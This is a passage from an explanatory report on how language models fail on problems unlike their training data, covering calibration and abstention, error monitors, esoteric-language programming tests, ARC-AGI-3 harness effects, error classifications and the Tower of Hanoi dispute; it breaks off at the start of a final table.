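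However, the system can gain those extra points only if it recognises the unfamiliar cases. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose it is calibrated on familiar cases but also reports 90% confidence on unfamiliar ones, where it is right only 40% of the time. It will follow the rule perfectly, answer every unfamiliar question and lose 1.4 points on each, on average. Too little confidence also lowers the score. A system that is right 90% of the time on some new kind of question but reports 60% confidence will abstain and forgo an average of 0.6 points each time.

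Kalai and colleagues suggest checking a model by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different confidence targets. This would expose the miscalibration if the test included unfamiliar questions. Passing on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model is calibrated on questions unlike its training data, which the paper lists among the causes of model error. Developers would still have to build a good monitor, though the scoring rule gives them a reason to do so.

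### Guessing and abstaining on longer problems

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a test of spatial reasoning, shows how differently models behave as problems get harder. Each question comes with a story about objects on a grid, told in sentences such as "XEX is to the right of XDU". The model has to work out where one object lies relative to another by chaining together a given number of these sentences (the reasoning depth). There are eight possible directions, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. In the main test, models first saw five worked examples with depths of up to 10.

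| Reasoning depth | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 5 | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 15% | 1% |

Both are OpenAI models, but o1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. By these figures, o1 does much worse than the other model on deep problems, and far worse than chance. McPheat and colleagues found that as depth grows, ordinary language models tend to guess at random, while reasoning models begin to abstain. o1 often replied that the story did not contain enough information.

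The researchers count the reply "the story doesn't settle it" as wrong, because a separate logic program had solved every problem from the same story. They are right about the content, since the story did settle the answer even though the model couldn't work it out. A reader who believed the reply would look for missing sentences instead of trying a better solver. But the reply was still useful as a warning not to rely on the model.

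With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the ranking at depth 10 would probably reverse. GPT-4o is right on 21% of these problems, so if it never abstains, it scores 0.21 − 0.79 × 3 = −2.16 per question. o1 is right on 4%, so it would score 0.04 if it abstained on all the others. Some of its other replies were probably wrong answers, but o1 would stay ahead unless wrong answers made up more than about 73% of all its replies.

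The abstentions also depended on more than the difficulty of the problem. At depth 5, o1 was right 47% of the time with no worked examples and 21% of the time with five. The researchers attribute such drops to the model replying more often that the information was insufficient, and suggest that the examples may have encouraged it to express uncertainty. Whatever the cause, a monitor that responds to the presence of examples is not tracking only the model's chance of being right. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle greater depths. In this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were well above the guess rate at depth 10, though they approached it at depth 100.

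### Does the monitor need a monitor?

A monitor is itself an inference strategy, since it uses information about a case to determine whether to trust another strategy. It therefore has a training domain and can fail outside it. If every strategy needs a monitor to be free of fault, the monitor needs one too, and so on without end. Rieskamp raises a similar problem for the view that people choose strategies by weighing costs and benefits. People would need a strategy for the weighing and a way to select that strategy.

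His own theory avoids the regress as an account of how people choose, because earnings raise a strategy's expectancy without any further choice. But learning from earnings also has limits, as the people who kept using take-the-best show. Some method has to operate without supervision, and that method may be outside its domain.

Whether this matters depends on what the monitor is for. If the aim is to make fewer errors, a single fallible monitor can help a lot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a strategy gets 60% of those wrong. A monitor flags 70% of the unfamiliar cases, whether or not the strategy would have got them right, and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Each further monitor does the same, independently, with the cases that earlier monitors did not flag.

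| Monitors | Errors left on unfamiliar cases | Errors the last monitor prevented | Familiar cases the last monitor flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 18 | 42 | 45 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 43 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 41 |

Each further monitor adds much less benefit than the last but takes almost as many resources, so a sensible engineer stops after one or two. The regress is harmless here because nobody has a reason to follow it very far.

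These figures assume that the monitors miss different cases. If engineers trained the second monitor on the same scans as the first, it may miss the same children and prevent no further errors. A monitor is most useful when it depends on something the strategy doesn't use. An age check needs only a date of birth, so it works on children's scans however much their bones differ from those in the fracture program's training scans. Checking forecasts against the actual weather would reveal a failure of any kind, but too late for the first morning.

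The regress does rule out a guarantee. Balcan and colleagues' learner can certify its answers only if one of its hypotheses is true in both domains, and it cannot check this from its training examples. A monitor whose only input is the sky cannot detect concept shift either, because a red dawn looks the same in the valley as on the coast. So it would be unreasonable to fault her method of reading the sky for giving no warning on the day she arrived. But she knew she had moved, and a monitor that used this fact could have prompted her to start new records.

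## How well do language models reason on problems unlike their training data?

The forecaster at least knows that she has moved, but someone who asks a language model a question usually can't tell whether the question is outside the model's training domain, because the companies that make the strongest models do not disclose their training data.

Publishing the data would solve only part of the problem. Suppose someone rewrites the old riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river so that it involves three quarrelling diplomats in a lift. The new wording may appear nowhere in the training data, but the original riddle surely appears many times. The rewritten riddle has new content in a familiar form, and a version with nine diplomats would also be new in length. Which of these differences matters depends on what the model relies on, as it did for the fracture program.

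Test questions can also leak into the training data, a problem called contamination. Hugh Zhang and colleagues, cited in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), compared models' scores on a popular set of school arithmetic problems with their scores on a new set of the same kind. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set.

Researchers look for problems that are likely to be unfamiliar to the model. They can put ordinary problems into a rare format, such as a little-used programming language, and compare the results with those for a common format. This shows how much the change of format matters, but the rare format may also be harder in itself. They can invent games and keep them secret so that no model can have memorised the solutions, though a model may have been trained on similar games. They can also train a small model themselves, so that they know exactly what was in its training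 data, but the results may not hold for much larger models.

### Programming in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked models to solve each problem in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented mostly as jokes or challenges:

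- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 programs cover a two-dimensional grid, and the computer can read them in four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds everything, even numbers, by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays whose dialogue does the calculating.

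A program in any of these languages can in principle compute whatever a Python program can. To estimate how much training data exists for each, Sharma and Chopra counted the public projects labelled with its name on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This measure is indirect because nobody outside the companies knows which projects their models were trained on.

They tested GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. Every prompt included documentation for the language. A program counted as correct only if it gave the right output for all six test inputs. The table shows the best result any model achieved with any prompting method, and the most common type of error in GPT-5.4's first attempts. A program with a syntax error breaks the rules of the language and never runs, while one with a logic error runs but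 gives the wrong output.

| Language | GitHub projects | Best accuracy | GPT-5.4's main type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | Logic |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | Syntax |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | Logic |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Syntax |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | Syntax |

The main control was Python, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. They also solved all 80 in JavaScript, so the algorithms themselves were not the obstacle. In the rare languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level.

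Giving the models three worked examples made little difference on average. Across all five models and languages, they wrote 26 correct programs in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 with them. Even this small gain is hard to interpret, because an appendix lists the examples under the names of test problems, although according to the paper's main text they did not give away solutions to those problems. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, nine correct programs in Befunge-98, when it received feedback on how its program had failed on the test inputs and could revise it up to five times.

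Sharma and Chopra think the type of error changes as training data become scarcer. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 35–60% of GPT-5.4's attempts had logic errors and only 15–20% had syntax errors. The model had usually identified the right kind of algorithm but translated it wrongly, for example by sending execution in the wrong direction across the Befunge grid. In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could run. On their account, some exposure to a language teaches a model to write valid programs but not to implement its algorithms correctly, and with less exposure it doesn't learn to write valid programs at all.

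The number of projects in each language does not fully explain the results. Models did best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer projects. The design of the languages is a likely reason. A Befunge-98 program that prints "Hello World!" can contain those words spelled backwards, while a Whitespace program gives no visible clue to what it does.

The test may also partly explain the models' complete failure in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters, but their software rejected any program that contained one. Models kept adding English introductions and other visible text, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Software that ignored visible characters might have run some of these answers, though the spaces in the English text would probably have broken them. Sharma and Chopra ruled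 out one technical explanation by checking that the models' text encoding can reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly.

A larger difficulty is that the rare languages are also awkward to use. Sharma and Chopra reply that hardness alone doesn't explain such low scores, since models have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But those models used notations common in training data, so their success does not show how hard it is to write in Brainfuck. One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation, which shows that the task is possible, but they did not measure how other people would do.

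They accept that separating the effect of scarce training data from that of difficulty would require an invented language of fixed complexity and models with different amounts of exposure to it. Their results are also limited to models from early 2026 or earlier, working without tools. A model that could run Python might have written a Python program to generate the Brainfuck.

### Small models with known training data

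Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own models so that they could control what the training data contained. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They suspected that the model was reproducing patterns of steps from its training data, though many people take such steps as a sign that it is working the problem out.

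Their models learned to transform short strings of letters with two operations. Rotating replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and shifting moves the first letter to the end. If the task is to rotate LAMP and then shift it, the steps are

LAMP → YNZC → NZCY.

In the opposite order they are

LAMP → AMPL → NZCY.

The final answer is the same but the intermediate step differs, which made it possible to check a model's reasoning separately from its answer. The table shows the results for a model given a pair of operations absent from its training data.

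| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate steps correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift–shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

The models made no errors on pairs from their training. A model that had never rotated twice in a row got the first rotation right and then did what had usually followed it in training. Given LAMP, it would correctly write YNZC, then shift it to NZCY instead of rotating it back to LAMP. A model trained to rotate and then shift still wrote the steps in that order when asked to shift first. Its answers were all correct because the order doesn't affect the result, so neither the answers nor the fluency of the steps would have revealed that it was using the wrong procedure.

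Zhao and colleagues also tested models on an operation that was missing from their training, and accuracy was 0%. If a model has seen only rotations, nothing in its training determines what the name of the other operation means, so no learner could do better except by luck. The first two rows of the table are fairer tests and better evidence about reasoning, because those models had seen both operations.

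Small changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. A model trained only on one-step problems could not do two-step problems, and vice versa. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the wording of the task did more harm than deleting or replacing an existing one. Changes to the letters or to the names of the operations mattered more than changes to the rest of the instruction.

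The models learned the unseen kind of task quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015% of their training data. This may be evidence that they had depended on having seen each kind of task. But it also suggests that they had already learned most of what the new task required, since a model starting from scratch would presumably have needed many more examples.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. The guarantee from Sterkenburg and Grünwald applies only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and this theorem adds a term for the difference between the two. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

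test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)).

Here *n* is the number of training examples and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. If a tenth of the test cases are of a new kind and the rest are as before, Δ is 0.1 and the limit rises by 20 percentage points. If all the test cases are new, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 200%. The theorem is then consistent with any result, including a perfect score, so the evidence that models fail on new tasks comes entirely from the experiments.

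The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they failed in similar ways across this range. Commercial models differ from these in training as well as size, because they learn from an enormous variety of text, while even the largest of these models saw only the letter tasks. Comparing models of different sizes therefore doesn't show whether more varied training would help.

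Zhao and colleagues also trained two broadly trained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, further on the letter tasks and found the same trends. This is better evidence, though intensive training on a narrow task might itself have made these models repeat the pattern they had just been trained on. They acknowledge that the letter tasks may not capture the richness of natural language, and that nobody can precisely measure the shift from a commercial model's training data while those data remain secret.

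### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what each control does and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both the share of games solved and the number of actions the player needs.

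ARC Prize bases its official scores on games it keeps off the internet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that reporting top scores only on hidden tasks reduces the risk of overfitting and contamination in earlier versions of the test. It describes one set of tasks as fully private and theoretically free from leakage. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a semi-private set, which is less protected because testing a company's model usually means sending the games to the company's servers.

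Models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test gives the best score at release as 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (Early reports such as Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* had put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%.) ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. In July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% under the same general conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

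### What the harness contributes

The conditions differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In these games, the harness shows the model the current state of play, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines what information from earlier turns is available to it.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

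| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model produced both columns, so the gap does not show improvement over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although GPT-5.6 had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain.

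The gap shows that a low score in one harness doesn't prove a model can't work out the rules of a game. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. Much of its difficulty in the Standard harness seems to have come from lacking access to its own earlier reasoning. Psychologists would call this a limit on performance rather than competence, as when nested clauses overload a speaker's short-term memory.

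Whether such a limit should count against a model depends on the task. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down, and that skill matters to anyone who needs a model to work from its own notes. But the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their earlier moves and had no notepad, so neither harness reproduces the conditions in which they played.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own setup kept it and summarised older material. The model improved a great deal, but if its score only tripled, it was still far below Astra's 99.9%. Astra must therefore have been a better player as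 well as having a helpful harness.

Another harness may have raised scores more. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software supplier Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the supplier's harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. Strands Agents reported the higher score itself, and the two scores may not be for the same set of games.

Several models have done about as well as Astra since September. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's list of results showed 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list puts scores from both harnesses in the same column, including Astra's Provider Adapter score and Opus 5's Standard score, so the November figures do not show how much the models themselves have improved since July.

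### A better strategy or a wider training domain?

When a model goes from failing at unfamiliar games to winning them, its strategy for learning new rules may have improved, or its training may have come to include games of this kind, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Keeping the test games hidden protects against memorised solutions, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar games.

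Astra's play gives some evidence of a better strategy. ARC Prize found that Astra took notes on each game in a compact code it had devised, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In another harness, where it could run programs, it wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra also did not win by trying everything, since with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

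However, practice on similar games could teach a model to do all of this. Experienced puzzle-game players also know what to test first and what is worth writing down. A large improvement doesn't rule out this explanation either, since in experiments by Zhao and colleagues a tiny amount of relevant training turned near-total failure into success.

Scores on the older ARC-AGI tests, which use static puzzles, suggest that skill on one kind of unfamiliar problem does not always carry over to another. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on the first test, and 92.5% and 90.4% on the second, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6 on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model released in November, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. The games require exploration and a good memory for past events, so a model may score low because it lacks these,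 without being any worse at the reasoning that the puzzles test.

The most direct evidence would come from a controlled experiment in which a developer trains two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises on invented games. The table shows two possible results.

| | New games: with practice | New games: without | Brainfuck problems: with practice | Brainfuck problems: without |
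|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible result A | 80% | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Possible result B | 80% | 20% | 45% | 10% |

In both results, the practice raises scores on new games by 60 percentage points. In result A, it raises scores on the programming problems by only 2 points, so it has mostly widened the range of games the model can handle. In result B, it raises them by 35 points, which would be good evidence that it has taught the model a more general way of learning rules, since the programming problems are very different from the games. The two explanations can both be true, because varied training may be how a model acquires a better strategy.

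Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a commercial model, but they can write new tests after its training has ended. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. A useful next test would change those features to measure whether scores fall gradually or collapse. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems, and perhaps new languages, to EsoLang-Bench in November 2026 and every six months after that. If models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also do much better on those problems, a wider domain of games would not explain their progress well, unless developers had also started training them on Brainfuck.

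## How should a model's errors on unfamiliar problems be classified?

Scores on new tests show how often models fail, but not what kinds of errors they make. *BeyondBench* (2025), which presents a set of reasoning problems, reproduces one failure in detail. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B was given the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The stack had seven disks, which take at least 127 moves. The model's first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It went on listing illegal moves, and at move 63 it reported that all the disks had reached the target peg.

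A model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi might have forgotten the rule about disk sizes, lost track of the disks, or recited a half-remembered solution to a smaller puzzle. These explanations call for different repairs, and some reflect worse on the model's strategy than others. Researchers have sorted errors by the stage of reasoning at which they occur, by how the model's uncertainty develops, and by cause.

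### Sorting by stage of reasoning

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave a model competition mathematics problems in nine languages other than English and had it reason either in English or in the language of the problem. They sorted its wrong answers into five categories. The table combines two of these in one row because their shares of the errors hardly changed.

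| Category | Example | Share when reasoning in English | Share when reasoning in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Concludes "if B then A" from "if A then B" | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| Conceptual | Uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Output generation | Repeats the same phrase endlessly | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Problem comprehension, or calculation | Finds the area instead of the perimeter, or takes 3 × 7 to be 22 | 30.3% | 29.4% |

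Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each wrong answer one label for its most important mistake. It labelled 100 answers for each language and setting, or 1,800 in all. Native speakers of Chinese, Telugu, French and Japanese checked 20 answers per language, about 4% of the total, and found high agreement. No one checked the labels in Latvian, for which Barua and colleagues report an unusually high share of comprehension errors (about 34%).

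When the model reasons in a language other than English, it makes more errors of all kinds, but reasoning errors make up a smaller share of the total, which can be misread as a drop in their number. If it got 40 of 100 problems wrong in English and 80 wrong in the other language, it would make about 19 reasoning errors in English and 28 in the other language.

Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, use labels that describe the whole attempt. Their problems involve shapes, terrain and routes, and a program scores each answer. When an attempt scored below 0.6, a judge model chose one of five labels:

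- **Evasion:** the model declined or returned an empty answer.
- **Trivialised:** it solved an easier problem.
- **Runaway overthinking:** it reasoned at length without producing a usable answer.
- **Local-only:** the parts were plausible but did not fit together.
- **Near-miss:** the answer was mostly right and failed a single check.

The judge, GPT-5.2-chat, had the scoring program's report, so it did not have to work out whether an answer was wrong. But it was closely related to GPT-5.2, one of the three models under test, and it had no access to Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning.

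Evasion made up 68% of GPT-5.2's failures without tools and 44% when it could run Python and search the web, so the label partly reflects the tools available to the model. It covers both giving up too early and sensibly abstaining. In one case, a model called a problem about dividing a set of points into triangles computationally infeasible and gave no answer. On problems of that kind, GPT-5.2 was right 16% of the time without tools and 64% with them.

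Labels of this sort show where to look for a fault, but not whether the unfamiliar domain caused it, since someone who multiplies carelessly makes calculation errors on familiar problems too. Comparing how often each label occurs in the two domains is more informative. In Barua and colleagues' study, output errors were almost absent when the model reasoned in English, so the output errors in the less familiar language were probably due to the language and not to the mathematics.

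### Sorting by the course of uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

measures how uncertain the model is. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, *H* is about 0.69, and if one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06.

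Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used entropy and four similar measures to predict which answers would be wrong. They made predictions from the first 128 tokens of the model's reasoning, from longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and from the full text. In some cases, an opening predicted failure better than the full text did. They call this committed failure, because the model seems to have settled on a wrong path early. In other cases, the full text predicted failure best, which they call persistent uncertainty.

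Thoria and colleagues studied 23 combinations of a model and a set of problems, of which 14 showed committed failure and nine persistent uncertainty. These labels come from a statistical comparison, not from a person or judge model. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, including all 14 committed ones. But a combination counts as committed only if some opening section predicts better than the full text, so those 14 successes follow from the definition. With several lengths to choose from, one will also often beat the full text by chance. The pooled advantage of the opening section was only 0.013 on a scale that goes up to 1.

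Each label applies to a model on a particular problem set, not to a single error. Qwen3.5-2B showed committed failure on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions, but persistent uncertainty on programming problems. The larger Qwen3.5-9B showed persistent uncertainty on the same science questions. The labels therefore cannot show what kind of error Qwen3-4B made at move 23.

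The distinction helps decide how to catch errors. A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. This check can miss committed failures, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. A committed failure does not by itself show that the strategy is defective. On her first morning in the valley, the forecaster would have settled on a wrong forecast early and confidently, using a method that had worked for thirty years.

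### Sorting by cause

Kalai and colleagues, who proposed penalising wrong answers, list several causes of model error, including distribution shift, computational hardness and faulty training data. A problem is computationally hard if no practical program could solve it in the time available. Faulty training data causes errors because a model can learn the mistakes in it perfectly.

Knowing an error's cause is more useful for judging whether the model is defective than knowing the stage at which the error arose. If no strategy could have solved the problem, the model is not at fault for failing to solve it, though it might be at fault for giving a confident wrong answer. A model that repeats a popular misconception may have learned well from bad examples, in which case the fault lies with whoever chose them. An error after distribution shift may come from misapplying a good strategy, but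 the same shift would also expose a bad one.

A single answer does not show what caused an error. Identifying the cause requires a comparison in which one possible cause varies and the others do not, and such comparisons are hard to arrange. In EsoLang-Bench, for instance, the rare languages were also awkward to use, so errors could have come from either property. Causes can also combine. A Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks has a very long solution, so few people have written one out for a model to learn from.

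### Competence and performance in machines

According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that their results may differ because researchers gave them the task differently, not because their underlying competence differs.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. A model that has the competence can still fail because of other factors. One is an extra demand of the task, such as a strict answer format. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions another, interference between different circuits in the model's network.

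The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a competence it lacks. Anyone who saw the right answers from Zhao and colleagues' small models, but not the wrongly ordered steps, would have made this mistake. By contrast, judging GPT-6 Astra only by its score in ARC Prize's Standard harness would have been auxiliary oversight.

People can also judge models by a stricter standard than they apply to humans. *Language Models as Models of Language* cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A linguist does this by demanding near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring people's slips of grammar.

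One objection is that a defender could excuse any failure as a performance error, and then no result could count as evidence that a competence is missing. L. Jonathan Cohen came close to doing this for people when he attributed all their bad reasoning to performance.

The objection is fair unless each excuse is tested separately. A defender should name the factor that caused the failure, and someone should then remove that factor while keeping the problem equally hard. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of long problems, and its defender blames the cap on answer length. If doubling the cap raises the score to 85%, the excuse was mostly right. If the score stays at 30%, the defender needs a different excuse, which must also be tested. Credit for a success should be tested too, for example by changing a feature that the model could be using as a shortcut.

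### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute in which both sides relied on such arguments. The Apple researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made each one larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to reason less, though they were well below their token limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

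Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. He argued that the models had reached the length limits on their answers, or had stopped early to avoid reaching them.

The length of a solution is easy to calculate. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

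*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1.

Since *M*(1) = 1, this gives *M*(*n*) = 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move, and most of the models could use up to 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
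| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

So a model could not have written out the answer for 13 or more disks. It may not have had room for 12 either, because a model that drafted the list once while reasoning could not have repeated it as its answer. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the allowance. Lawsen accepts that this is well below the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. In one attempt to repeat the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

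If a model's only error is stopping too soon, its output should be an unfinished list of legal moves. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues instead report illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, at around move 40 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 moves with ten. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

One result is especially hard to explain by the length of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution are the same in both puzzles, because moving 12 disks to the third peg begins with moving the top ten there. The early moves with 12 disks were therefore no harder, and a model that applied the same rule to both puzzles should have got equally far.

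Occasional slips could by themselves make a model's success rate collapse as disks are added. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would solve five disks, which take 31 moves, 73% of the time (0.99<sup>31</sup>), seven disks 28% of the time and eight disks 8% of the time. Models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues switched this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1. It still collapsed at eight disks, a size it had solved 18.2% of the time with the randomness on, so random choice was not the main cause. A model can still make slips without it.

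Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but accuracy did not improve. Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were right, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. But writing a program that generates the 32,767 moves is a different task from working through them, and programs for this puzzle are common enough that a model may reproduce one from its training data. Lawsen's test shows that the models could state the method, but they may still have been unable to follow it for long.

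In a later rerun, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one had ended. This kept each answer fairly short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without making progress.

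### River crossings with no solution

In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With *N* pairs and a boat that holds *k* people, the puzzle has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or

*N* ≤ 2*k* − 1.

A boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues originally also used this boat for six or more pairs, and marked every answer to those puzzles wrong. Lawsen says that models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible. That may have happened, but his comment gives no example of such a reply, and a model that listed moves for an impossible crossing did make an error.

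Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

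Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with 10 trials of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because one pair can stay in it and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With five pairs and a boat for three, no simple routine works, and the model has to search for a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The 100-pair result also shows that the model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when they followed a simple pattern.

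### Five tests in order

The points above suggest some questions to ask about an error before drawing conclusions from it. The order below is this report's synthesis, and none of these researchers has proposed it as a procedure.

| Test | Result | Class it supports |
|---|---|---|
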